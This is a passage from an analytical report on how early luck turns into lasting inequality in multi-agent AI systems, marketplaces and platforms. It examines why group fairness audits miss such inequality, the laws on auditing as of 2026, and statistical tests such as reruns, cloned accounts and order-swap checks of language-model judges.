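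Identical models ended up in unequal positions, but early luck was probably not the cause. The software favoured types that were already prominent, but it picked at random within each type, so agents of the same type were equally likely to come up. Zhang and Krishnamurthy also assume that the process has a single stable resting point on average, and prove that the network approaches it. If they are right, the same type ends up leading in every run, regardless of which is ahead early on, whereas a Pólya urn settles at a different share each time.

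The roles also affect the measure of influence, which is the communication a type sends divided by the communication it receives. Since an explainer's job is to send information, part of its higher score may reflect its instructions.

In their experiment, Zhang and Krishnamurthy kept the finished networks unchanged and let the agents exchange information for five rounds on each of 50 questions. Correct answers spread when the central agents were the more reliable ones, and false claims spread when they were the less reliable ones. Reducing the weight of messages from the dominant type to the other type lowered the quality of the answers in the first case and modestly improved it in the second. Preferential attachment can therefore improve a team's answers, but only if something other than early popularity puts the more reliable agents at the centre.

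#### Elites among identical agents

*Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) comes closer to a test with identical claimants, because all the agents in a run shared the same model, prompt and tools. Teams of 8 to 512 agents worked on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. When one agent posted a claim, such as a partial answer, others could revise it, contradict it, merge it with other claims or delegate parts of the work. The researchers traced more than 1.5 million of these interactions.

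Claims that already had responses attracted more, especially in larger teams. In large teams, the most active tenth of the agents contributed up to about 34% of the work, 24 percentage points more than an equal share. In a Pólya urn that starts with one ball for each of many identical claimants, the top tenth also ends up with about a third. The match may be a coincidence, but the urn shows that work can become this concentrated without any difference in ability.

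Chance can account for some of the top tenth's 34% share of the work, even without reinforcement. Venkatesh and Cui compare that share with the 10% the top tenth would do if all agents contributed equally. If software handed out pieces of work at random, five per agent on average, the busiest tenth would still do about 18%. Position also plays a part, since some teams had a star or hierarchical layout, where an agent in the middle handles more messages regardless of how its ideas rank.

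It is also unclear how long an elite lasts. Venkatesh and Cui define the share within a single chain of work that grows out of one claim, and different chains may have different leaders. They write that agents whose claims attract early attention remain central. Their model of how agents pick claims uses an exponent like g in the two-seller formula, and their evidence for reinforcement is that this exponent is above zero. But a gap eventually fades if the exponent is below 1, so a positive value alone doesn't show lock-in.

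Doing more of the work also isn't obviously a benefit to an agent, as an order is to a seller. It matters mainly because it decides whose reasoning shapes the answer. Success was highest at moderate levels of activity, and 68% of the most intense runs failed. In small teams with short chains, agents merged results about 21 times for every hundred steps that expanded the work, but only seven times in the largest chains of 512-agent teams. Venkatesh and Cui then added a rule that made agents stop and merge their results once a chain had branched too far. The rule reduced the top agents' share of the work and raised the success rate by 2% to 12%, depending on the task and the team's layout.

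### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Outside the laboratory, the most visible example is Moltbook, a discussion site similar to Reddit that opened on 28 January 2026. AI agents are supposed to do the posting and voting while people watch. For *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments by 15,083 accounts from the site's first 12 days.

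Attention was far more unequal than activity. The Gini coefficient was 0.601 for posts per account and 0.992 for upvotes, and the top 1% of accounts received 97% of all upvotes. Without those accounts, the coefficient for upvotes was still 0.786. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) found that comments and replies in a snapshot from 2 February were less concentrated than upvotes, but the top tenth of agents still received nearly half of them.

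Accounts that started posting earlier received far more upvotes. Price and colleagues sorted the accounts that had posted into four equal groups by the date of their first post. From earliest to latest, the groups averaged 1,692, 33, 16 and 1.9 upvotes per account. A few very popular accounts inflate the first average, but the median was also higher in the earliest group, at 21 upvotes compared with one in the latest.

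This looks like the first-mover advantage in preferential attachment, but Price and colleagues decline to draw that conclusion. Late arrivals had less time to collect votes before the data ended. The first accounts may have had more skilled operators, help from the site's launch publicity or less competition. Good posters may also have joined sooner.

The accounts also had unequal claims to upvotes. Different people set up the agents and wrote the prompts and objectives behind what they did, so Hou and Ji describe Moltbook as a hybrid of people and AI. Some accounts discussed memory and identity, many others published formulaic messages to create cryptocurrency tokens, and 46% of all accounts posted or commented only once. Such differences could produce large gaps in upvotes without luck. Separating luck from these differences would require running the site again with the same agents, but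 it has run only once.

People may have run some of the accounts. Reuters reported a security flaw during the first week, which also suggested that the site did little or nothing to verify whether a person or a program ran an account. The votes are even harder to interpret because the public data give only the totals, not who voted. One post received 886,840 upvotes, about 59 times the number of accounts that Price and colleagues saw posting or commenting. Accounts that never posted or commented could have cast those votes, since Moltbook had reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by then.

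## What fairness audits by protected group can and cannot detect

When the claimants are people, the most common fairness check is a group audit, which compares outcomes or error rates between groups that differ in a protected attribute. Moltbook's accounts have no sex or race, so this check can't be used on them. Most of the law on biased software either prescribes a group audit or relies on the idea of discrimination behind it. The simplest version is easy to run because it needs only a count of who applied and who got through in each group. But it ignores everything that happens within a group, including most of the inequality in the earlier examples.

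### A group audit, step by step

Suppose a screening tool assesses 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B for the same kind of job, and passes 200 from A and 150 from B.

The auditor starts with the selection rates, which are 40% and 30%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.75. American federal agencies adopted 0.8 as a warning threshold in 1978, usually called the four-fifths rule. It is only a rule of thumb, so a ratio just above or below 0.8 doesn't settle whether there was discrimination.

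Next comes a significance test, to see whether chance could have produced the gap. The usual statistic is

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the overall selection rate, here 35%. The result is 3.3, and if the tool treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 1,100 audits. American courts have often become suspicious when z is above two or three.

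The ratio and the test can lead to different conclusions. If only 20 people from each group had applied and 8 and 6 had passed, the ratio would still be 0.75, but z would be 0.7, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. With 100,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 49%, the ratio is 0.98, but z is 4.5.

A more demanding audit also compares error rates, which requires knowing who could actually have done the job.

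| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Able to do the job | 250 | 200 |
| Able and passed | 175 | 120 |
| Not able but passed | 25 | 30 |
| Share of able applicants rejected | 30% | 40% |
| Share of passed applicants who are able | 87.5% | 80% |

The tool wrongly rejects a larger share of able applicants from B than from A. If its error rates for B had matched those for A, it would have passed 170 people from B (70% of 200 plus 10% of 300), and the impact ratio would have been 0.85. So part of the gap in selection rates comes from the tool's errors and part from a difference between the two groups of applicants.

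But employers rarely have the full table, because of selective feedback. An employer who hires everyone who passes learns only the last row. The tool is harsher on group B's able applicants, but that row makes it look too generous to B, because a smaller share of B's recruits can do the job.

The comparison is easier when the outcome can be observed for people on both sides of the cut-off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites ProPublica's analysis of the COMPAS reoffending scores, which found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as White defendants.

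The auditor never asks which members of a group passed. If the tool assessed the same thousand people every month and always passed the same 350, each month's figures would be identical to those above.

### What the law requires in December 2026

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 comes closest to prescribing this audit. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. Employers may use software that largely makes or steers hiring and promotion decisions only if an independent auditor has checked it within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the audit. Under the city's rules, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each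 group that scored above the median.

The rules set no pass mark and require neither a significance test nor a comparison of error rates. An employer whose audit finds an impact ratio of 0.5 satisfies this law by publishing that result, though it may still be liable for discrimination under other laws. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while the Comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department has since gained money and staff and become more aggressive in general, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients.

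The European Union's AI Act has broader duties, but the relevant ones, which cover high-risk systems such as software for hiring, school admissions and credit scoring, do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 but were delayed, partly because technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

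Two articles of the Act are relevant to arbitrary, lasting inequality. Article 10 requires companies that develop high-risk systems to examine their data for biases and correct them. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), describes these biases as those likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs.

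Article 15 is unusual in naming feedback loops, which can turn a lucky decision into a lasting advantage. However, its duty applies only when outputs are biased. If "biased" means the same as in Article 10, the duty probably does not cover a loop that keeps favouring one of two equally good applicants of the same sex and race, unless the loop harms a fundamental right. Courts cannot settle what "biased" means here until the rules apply.

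The amendment also makes group audits easier. An auditor has to know which group each person belongs to, and about 60% of the pymetrics applicants had not reported their race. A new Article 4a, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends that permission to companies that use such systems and to other kinds of AI.

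Colorado has moved away from bias prevention. Its 2024 AI law required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but a federal court blocked its enforcement in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

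Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not require bias audits. Companies must tell people when software materially influences a decision about their job, schooling, housing, credit or similar matters. If the outcome is unfavourable, the company must explain the software's part in it within 30 days. The person can then have false data corrected and ask for a human to review the decision, as far as is commercially reasonable. State laws against discrimination still apply.

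The right to review could help victims of bad luck because people can request it whatever group they belong to. But the reviewer sees one decision at a time, and the company has no duty to correct scores and predictions, in which earlier luck has often accumulated. The law also leaves out advertising, product recommendations and search. It covers work only where the result is, or may be, an employer-employee relationship, so it would not cover the T-shirt sellers and probably not most freelancers. Colorado's attorney general is still writing the detailed rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a US Chamber of Commerce submission, Crenshaw (2026) complains that the state has offered businesses only an informal promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". Feedback loops that lock in early luck are rarely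 intentional, so enforcement with that focus would rarely target them.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They require companies to offer either an opt-out or an appeal to a human, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Hiring and admissions tools are exempt from this requirement if they only assess ability and do so without unlawful discrimination. A tool that rejects the same able people every year could meet those conditions.

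US federal policy has changed most on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes one group and the employer cannot justify it. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in 1971, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. Workers can still sue, because the order could not repeal the statute.

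In one such lawsuit, Derek Mobley alleges that he was rejected for more than a hundred jobs at employers using Workday's software. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed an age-discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other older applicants. Mobley's complaint describes something like systemic rejection, but the legal claims depend on age, race and disability. Someone rejected as many times because of a model's random seed would have no equivalent claim.

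### How much of the inequality lies between groups

The Theil index, a measure of inequality, makes it possible to calculate how much a group audit leaves out. If person i receives bᵢ, and the average over all n people is μ, the index is

T = (1/n) × the sum over everyone of (bᵢ/μ) ln(bᵢ/μ).

A person who receives nothing contributes 0. The index is 0 when everyone receives the same amount and ln n when one person receives everything, or about 6.9 for a thousand people.

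The index can be split exactly. Let μ_g be the average in person i's group. Then bᵢ/μ is (bᵢ/μ_g) × (μ_g/μ), and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

ln(bᵢ/μ) = ln(bᵢ/μ_g) + ln(μ_g/μ).

Putting this into the formula and adding up group by group gives

T = the sum over groups of s_g × T_g + the sum over groups of s_g × ln(μ_g/μ),

where s_g is the group's share of everything handed out and T_g is the Theil index among its own members. The first sum is the inequality within groups. The second is the inequality between them, and it is 0 whenever the groups have the same average.

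Suppose groups A and B each have 500 people, and in each group 50 people get ten units and 450 get nothing. The average is one unit in both groups, so the between-group part is 0. Within each group, the index is (50 × 10 × ln 10)/500 = ln 10, or 2.30. The table compares this with a case in which 60 of the 100 winners are in group A.

| | 50 winners in each group | 60 winners in A, 40 in B |
|---|---|---|
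| Impact ratio | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Theil index, between groups | 0 | 0.02 |
| Theil index, within groups | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| Theil index, total | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the first case, the audit finds perfect equality although 900 people have nothing. In the second, the impact ratio is well below the warning threshold and z is 2.1, but the gap between the groups accounts for less than 1% of total inequality. Moving ten wins from group A to group B would satisfy the auditor and leave total inequality unchanged.

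Closing the gap between groups can increase overall inequality. Suppose two sellers in group A have six orders and two orders, and two in group B have three and one. A marketplace could equalise the groups by taking both orders from A's weaker seller and giving them to B's stronger one. Group A's sellers would then have six and none, and group B's would have five and one. The between-group part of the index would fall from 0.06 to 0, but the whole index would rise from 0.19 to 0.47.

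In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, Speicher and colleagues (2018) measured unfairness in prediction software with a family of inequality measures that includes the Theil index. They showed that minimising only the inequality between groups may increase both the inequality within groups and the total. They acknowledged that focusing on groups might be justified for legal or other reasons. Baumann's research also identified cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness left certain subgroups significantly worse off.

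Like a single month's Gini coefficient, the within-group part measures how much inequality there is, but not whether it is arbitrary or lasting. It would be 2.30 whether the hundred winners were much better than everyone else or a lottery chose a hundred new winners each month.

### When luck looks like discrimination

Group audits can also make the opposite error and flag a group disparity that arose by chance. Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people, 500 in each of two groups, enter a lottery for 20 places. An 11–9 split gives an impact ratio of 0.82, and a 12–8 split gives 0.67. The ratio therefore stays above 0.8 only if the split is 10–10 or 11–9, which happens about half the time. The other half of the time, the audit flags a lottery that treated everyone alike.

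The number of winners affects the chance of a false warning more than the number of applicants does. With 200 places for the same thousand people, that chance drops to about 7%. A significance test protects against these false warnings. For example, a 12–8 split gives a z of only 0.9, which is not significant.

That protection disappears if the winners stay the same and the auditor does not notice. Suppose the system runs the lottery once and keeps the result for 50 rounds, as it would with a fixed tie-breaking order. The auditor then counts 50,000 applications, with 600 wins in group A and 400 in group B. The selection rates are still 2.4% and 1.6%, but the number of applications per group in the formula rises from 500 to 25,000, which multiplies z by √50, to 6.4. If the 50,000 decisions were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about once in six billion times.

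The 50 rounds are not independent. There was one draw, with 20 winners, and copying its result 50 times adds no evidence about how the system treats the groups, so the correct z is still 0.9. With 50 identical rounds, even an 11–9 split gives a pooled z of 3.2. The pooled test therefore finds a significant group difference unless the split is exactly 10–10, and wrongly suggests discrimination in about 82% of such systems.

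Pooling would be right if each round had its own lottery. The thousand wins would then split close to 500–500, and the impact ratio would almost never fall below 0.8. Without a new lottery each round, it is a mistake to count repeated decisions about the same people separately. Platform logs make this mistake easy because they record every showing, job or ride as a separate line.

The warning about the 12–8 split is wrong about the cause, because the system did not respond to group membership. But while the result stands, members of group B receive a third less than members of group A, and people in group B may not care much whether prejudice or one unlucky draw is responsible. An auditor can report the gap as a harm to the group without treating it, or the pooled z of 6.4, as proof of bias.

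### When history counts as merit

Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness condition compares people instead of groups, requiring that two people's chances differ by no more than the people themselves do. The condition can also miss lasting inequality caused by luck if past sales count as a difference between people.

Suppose one of two identical sellers has won 90 of the last 100 orders, and an auditor measures the difference between them as the gap in their shares of past sales, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the marketplace gives each seller the top position with a probability equal to that share, their chances also differ by 0.8. The ranking passes because this gap is no larger than the measured difference. Every Pólya urn passes this check at every step, because a colour's chance of being drawn is its share of the balls. If the chances were instead proportional to the squares of the shares, the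 leader's chance would be 98.8%, the gap in chances would be 0.98, and the ranking would fail. A check that includes sales history therefore catches only reinforcement that is steeper than proportional, and it misses proportional reinforcement even though that never closes a gap on average.

Without past sales, the difference between the sellers is 0, and only a 50–50 chance passes the check. The check now flags the urn, but it also flags every use of experience, including good ones. Suppose two freelancers have similar qualifications, and clients were satisfied with 30 of the first one's 40 jobs and 10 of the second one's 40. Two equally good freelancers would almost never end up that far apart by chance, so a platform that ignored these records would send clients to worse workers. If the two freelancers in the example had done only four jobs each, with three successes against one, the records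 would be much weaker evidence, because two freelancers who each succeed half the time differ by at least that much in 29% of cases.

A compromise is to judge merit by how well a claimant used each chance, not by how many chances the claimant had. A marketplace could compare sellers by returns and complaints per order rather than by total orders. In the AliExpress model, a first order made a seller far more visible but gave buyers little information about quality, so nearly all of its effect would count as history rather than merit.

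Success rates also depend on luck, because of selective feedback. In the earlier example, 30% of equally good workers failed their first job and never got another, so their success rate is 0%. Comparing rates at face value would justify shutting them out, so the comparison must allow for how little one job reveals. Under the platform's uniform prior, a worker who failed her only job still has a 13% chance of being better than a colleague with seven successes in ten jobs. Shen and colleagues' standard for near-ties would therefore give her at least a 13% chance of being chosen ahead of him, whereas the platform gives her none.

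The same problem affects audits of accuracy. Auditors often check a model's error rates against records that earlier versions of the system helped to produce. In the example of the two equally good videos, the log showed a click rate of about 4% for the one that ranking had pushed down, although its true rate was 10%. A model that predicted 4% would match the log almost perfectly. Speicher and colleagues' measure has this weakness too. It gives a person a benefit of 1 for a correct prediction, 2 for an undeserved favourable one and 0 for an undeserved unfavourable one. If the predictions match records that the system has distorted, everybody has a benefit of 1 and the measured inequality is 0.

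Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, studied what happens when models learn from records of this kind. They trained a sequence of classifiers, each on labels produced by the one before it, and measured the changes against models trained on the original data. This fixed reference makes the drift visible. An auditor who compared the latest classifier only with its own training labels would be checking it against labels that include the previous classifier's mistakes.

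### What group audits are good for

Group audits are still useful because they check for discrimination, which is a different wrong from bad luck. A seller who is unlucky in one marketplace may do well in another, but a person's race or sex goes with them to every employer, bank and school, where it may already bring other disadvantages. Many societies have decided that such attributes should not determine what people get, so checking whether they do is worthwhile even if differences between groups account for less than 1% of the Theil index.

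A group audit also needs less information than any check on individuals. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio without defining merit or observing the same person repeatedly. One rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether the rejection was a mistake, but individual differences tend to average out across 500 applicants, so a consistent disadvantage to the group becomes visible.

Comparing groups can expose faults that have nothing to do with group membership itself. Baumann describes a widely used American health-care algorithm, meant to identify patients with high needs, that favoured White patients over Black ones. It did so because its designers used the cost of a patient's past care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was, which is another case of history counted as merit. Comparing racial groups revealed the error, but it presumably also affected White patients who had received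 less care than they needed.

Luck can also affect a whole group, as in Pokharel and colleagues' model of college places, and group audits suit such cases well. Wyllie and colleagues found that gaps between groups can develop over a sequence of models even when the initial data were unbiased. In one of their experiments, on the CelebA face images, accuracy fell by 15% within a few generations and the minority group disappeared from the data. Choosing training examples to keep every group represented reduced the damage, but this requires group labels, as an audit does.

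The experiment also suggests that an audit before release is not enough, since the first model in a sequence may pass and a later one fail. Wyllie and colleagues describe how people whom a system serves badly may stop using it, leaving fewer of them in the next round of data. New York's rules let an auditor omit from the impact ratios any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, so a group could shrink until the audit no longer had to include it.

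Audits that use finer groups can detect more. For example, New York's combinations of sex and race can reveal that a tool rejects Black women more often than either Black men or White women, which separate comparisons by sex and by race can hide. But if luck is unrelated to group membership, the gain is small. New York's two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories produce 14 combinations. If the thousand people in the earlier example, a hundred of them winners, are divided at random into 14 groups of about equal size, the between-group part of the Theil index averages about 0.06, less than 3% of the total.

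A hundred groups of ten would raise that to about 23%, and a thousand groups of one would raise it to 100%, at which point the audit compares individuals. But with groups of ten, about 35 of the hundred would have no winner purely by chance, and therefore an impact ratio of 0.

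## Tests that do detect lasting luck

If ten of a hundred sellers have nearly all the orders, an audit that compares individuals will show it. The auditor still has to find out whether those ten are the best sellers or the luckiest, and whether the same ten will lead next year.

### Why one history cannot settle it

A working marketplace has only one history, and researchers can't rerun it to see whether the winners would change. Its Gini coefficient would be the same whether the winners were better or luckier, so concentration alone cannot prove that they won by luck.

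Even a complete log of every order may not be enough to detect lasting luck. Suppose the red seller won k of n orders, in a particular sequence. In a Pólya urn that starts with one ball for each of two identical sellers, that sequence has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. Now suppose instead that there is no reinforcement and each shopper picks red with a fixed probability p that depends on how good red's product is. If p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the probability of the sequence is the average of p^k(1 − p)^(n − k) over all values of p, which is also k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. Every possible log is therefore as likely to come from identical sellers with reinforcement as from different sellers without it.

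To tell these apart, an auditor needs something the log does not contain, such as a second run of the market or a randomly assigned advantage. Six tests are available, and their requirements differ.

| Test | What it needs | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns | The system's code or rules, and a model of how people respond | The operator, or anyone if the rules and people's choices are public |
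| Twins | Permission or means to create accounts or listings | The operator and outsiders |
| Random early boosts | Something of value to give away | The operator, and outsiders on a small scale |
| Cut-off comparisons | Scores near the line and later outcomes | The operator, and researchers with access to records |
| Persistence statistics | Each claimant's results over several periods | The operator, and researchers with access to logs |
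| Swaps | The ability to query the judge | The operator, and outsiders if they can use the same model and instructions |

### Reruns

The auditor runs the system perhaps a hundred times with the same code and claimants, resetting every count and record and changing the random seed or the order of arrival each time. Unpredictability (U) is the average difference in a claimant's share between runs. If a seller gets about 3% of the orders in every run, that share is because of something about the seller or the rules. If a seller has 30% of the real market but gets 1% in most reruns, that lead is probably due to luck.

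Shoppers' choices depend on what they see, so once a rerun departs from the real history, the auditor has to simulate new choices. If the simulated shoppers are less influenced by popularity than real ones, the simulation will understate the role of luck. School admissions are easier to rerun because families have already submitted their preferences. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues could rerun Chile's lottery with students' real lists, assuming only that families would have submitted the same lists under another draw.

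A large platform could instead run parallel worlds live by showing the same creators to separate groups of viewers and keeping each group's counts and training data apart. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) analyses a related experiment in which a platform puts a fraction p of its creators and viewers into a closed cell. Each creator is in only one cell, so the platform cannot compare the same creator's results across cells. A small cell also changes how unequal the results are. Under one assumed rule for allocating viewers, the largest audience in the cell is about p^(1/α) times the largest on the full platform, where a smaller α means that a few creators dominate more. If the cell holds a tenth of the platform and α = 2, its top creator reaches about 32% as many people as the platform's top creator. The platform can therefore compare cells of the same size with each other, but not with the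 full platform.

### Twin accounts and listings

In a twin test, the auditor creates two identical accounts or listings at the same time and tracks how far their results diverge. Because the two are identical, they have equal claims to what the system allocates, but their results can also differ for reasons other than lasting luck.

*Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017, extending a 2013 paper) lists the main sources of such noise in search engines. The search company updates its index during the test, its data centres return different results, and it constantly tries out changes on some users. Results also depend on the user's location and previous search. When the researchers searched for "hawaii" and then immediately for the clothing shop Urban Outfitters, the results included its branches in Hawaii.

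Hannák and colleagues measured ordinary noise by adding a control account that was an exact copy of another. If two identical accounts run the same search at the same moment and 4% of their results differ, that 4% is noise. If an account with a different location has 15% different results, about 11 points of that difference come from location. With such controls, they attributed 11.7% of Google's results and 15.8% of Bing's to personalisation. Being logged in and the computer's location were the only features with an effect above the noise.

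An auditor looking for lasting luck has to use the control differently, because the gap between exact copies is now what needs explaining. The relevant noise is the gap that would arise if an independent coin toss decided each order. Under independent tosses, a twin's lead in one period would not predict its lead in the next.

#### How many twins an audit needs

Suppose a marketplace ranks listings like a Pólya urn, and gives each new listing a default score worth ten orders. An auditor creates several pairs of identical listings. For each pair, the auditor records which twin led over the pair's first 20 orders and by how much, and does the same for the next 20. Across the pairs, the correlation between the two leads is 0 if orders are coin tosses. In the urn, it is

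r = n / (n + s),

where n is the number of orders per period and s is the sum of the two default scores. Here r = 20/(20 + 20) = 0.5.

With 30 pairs, coin tosses would produce a correlation above 0.36 or below −0.36 in only one audit in 20. If the true correlation is 0.5, the audit has about an 80% chance of finding one above 0.36. For other correlations, the number of pairs that gives the same error rates is about

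3 + [5.6 / ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))]².

| Default score of each listing | Orders per pair in each period | Correlation | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 orders | 20 | 0.50 | about 30 |
| 10 orders | 5 | 0.20 | about 195 |
| 100 orders | 20 | 0.09 | about 950 |
| 100 orders | 200 | 0.50 | about 30 |

Following the twins for longer can therefore replace creating more of them. But finding that an early lead carries over is easier than finding out whether it lasts. In an urn, the first period's lead correlates as strongly with the tenth period's as with the second's, whereas the correlation falls if the gap is fading. An auditor might need up to 185 pairs to tell a fall from 0.5 to 0.25 apart from no fall.

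Collecting forty orders per pair could take years on a site like AliExpress, where listings waited more than two months on average for their first order. Marketplaces may also remove duplicate listings, and fake listings can take orders from real sellers. Twins are more practical in a video feed, where results arrive within minutes.

#### Cloned accounts on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, ran such a test on TikTok's main feed. They controlled the mobile app on simulated phones and found a way to copy an account's history by replaying its network traffic from a new account. The algorithm treated the copies indistinguishably, so the researchers could give several accounts the same history and then make them behave differently.

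Kaplan and colleagues began each run with an account that watched videos on one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) and skipped everything else in a feed of 200 videos. They then made four copies of the account. Over the next 200 videos, two copies skipped videos on the topic, and two marked them as "Not Interested". For a further 200 videos, one copy from each pair went back to watching the topic while the other continued as before. The researchers did this five times for each topic. Skipping and marking both reduced the amount of unwanted content, and marking usually worked better. But many of the accounts that started watching again soon had feeds full of the topic, especially cooking and fitness.

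These accounts belonged to viewers, who do not compete for exposure. To test for lasting luck among creators, an auditor would have to post identical videos from cloned creator accounts, which is harder because how the videos perform depends on real viewers.

Auditors also need to plan for unusable runs. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), only 323 of 567 runs with automated accounts met the researchers' criteria, partly because TikTok suspended accounts and some devices lost their internet connection. At that rate, an auditor who needs 30 usable pairs should start with at least 53. Results can also go out of date. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), an attempt to repeat earlier audits took about nine months of one person's work, and the platform's behaviour had changed significantly in the three years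 since the original studies.

### Random early boosts

Several experiments described earlier gave randomly chosen claimants an advantage, such as a T-shirt order, a donation or a first job. To test for lasting luck, an auditor has to stop giving the advantage and keep measuring. The auditor can then divide the later gain by the initial one. The gains from Bai and colleagues' T-shirt orders faded after the first month, while Pallais's newly hired freelancers were still pulling ahead of the control group after six months.

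Platforms can do this on a much larger scale. *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022) reports that Facebook picked 2% of its professional creators at random and showed their posts to more of their followers. These creators received 26% more likes and 9% more comments than another random 2%, and posted 0.19% more. A test for lasting luck would withdraw the extra exposure and check months later how much of the 26% increase in likes remained.

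An experiment that easily detects the initial gain may be too small to detect the part that lasts. The number of claimants needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect size, so if a tenth of the gain remains, detecting it takes about a hundred times as many claimants.

Like other randomized experiments, the test estimates only an average effect. Boosted claimants may also take exposure or orders from the control group, which makes the effect look larger than it is.

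### Comparisons at a cut-off

When a system accepts everyone above a certain score, an auditor can compare people just above the cutoff with people just below it, as Bol and colleagues did with Dutch grant applicants.

The auditor first chooses how close to the line people must be to be included. A narrow band makes the groups just above and just below the line more alike but leaves fewer people to compare. The auditor then checks that the groups were similar in ways the decision cannot have changed, such as age and earlier results. If the people just above the line already had much better records, somebody may have adjusted scores to get favourites over it.

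The company that made the decision often lacks the most important data, which is what happened to applicants afterward. A screening vendor may know that one applicant scored 0.49 and another 0.51, but not what either was earning three years later. Researchers have to find those outcomes elsewhere, for example in public lists of grants. The result applies only to people who scored near the cutoff.

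### Persistence in the logs

If an operator has a record of what each claimant received in several periods, simple statistics can show how much the order changes. Rank correlation compares the claimants' positions in two periods. It is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. A mobility table shows where the claimants from each part of the ranking ended up. For example, if there are a thousand sellers, a hundred of them are in the top tenth in January. About ten of those hundred would be in the top tenth in December if a fresh lottery decided the order every month, and all hundred would be if the order never changed.

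The third statistic is the number of claimants who never win, compared with the number that fresh lotteries would produce. In the earlier example of 100 applicants and ten rounds with ten places each, that number was about 35, with a standard deviation of about 3. A count above 41 would therefore be suspicious, and a count of 45 would be very unlikely. Real applicants apply different numbers of times, and to rounds with different odds. An auditor can allow for this by calculating each person's chance of losing every time and summing those chances to get the expected count, much like the independence baseline for rejections.

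These statistics measure how lasting an inequality is, but not whether it is arbitrary, because sellers may also stay on top by being the best. They are most useful as a first check. If the order in one period hardly predicts the order in the next, lasting luck cannot be a large problem, and the auditor can skip the more demanding tests. Otherwise, the auditor needs one of those tests or an independent measure of quality, like the graded T-shirts.

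The auditor also needs a full list of claimants, since a log may leave out those who never received anything. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026) used such a list, comparing AI recommendations of restaurants, cafes and bars with a complete census of the businesses in the market. In that study, businesses listed by an outside data provider at first seemed to have 1.7 times the odds of being recommended, but the advantage disappeared after the researchers corrected name-matching errors. In a persistence test, the same kind of error could split one seller into two, one that disappears and one that arrives, and make the market look more mobile than it is.

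### Swapping what should not matter

When a language model picks the winner, an auditor can test the model directly by giving it the same applicants or offers twice and changing only something that should be irrelevant, such as their order, account numbers or times of arrival.

This test also needs a noise control, because a model can give different answers to identical inputs. Suppose an auditor submits 200 pairs of equally good offers. The winner changes in 6 pairs (3%) when the auditor repeats the same input, and in 58 pairs (29%) when the auditor reverses the order. Order therefore accounts for about 26 of the 29 percentage points. Anyone can run this test on a publicly available model, but the result can depend on the wording of the instructions, as it did in Chen's experiments, so the auditor should test the exact instructions that the operator uses.

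A swap test shows that a single decision is arbitrary, but not that the effect lasts. The effect lasts only if the same sellers keep getting the favoured position, so the auditor also has to find out how the system arranges its inputs. Some swaps may also remove real information, since an early reply could mean that a contractor is available sooner.

### Who can get the data

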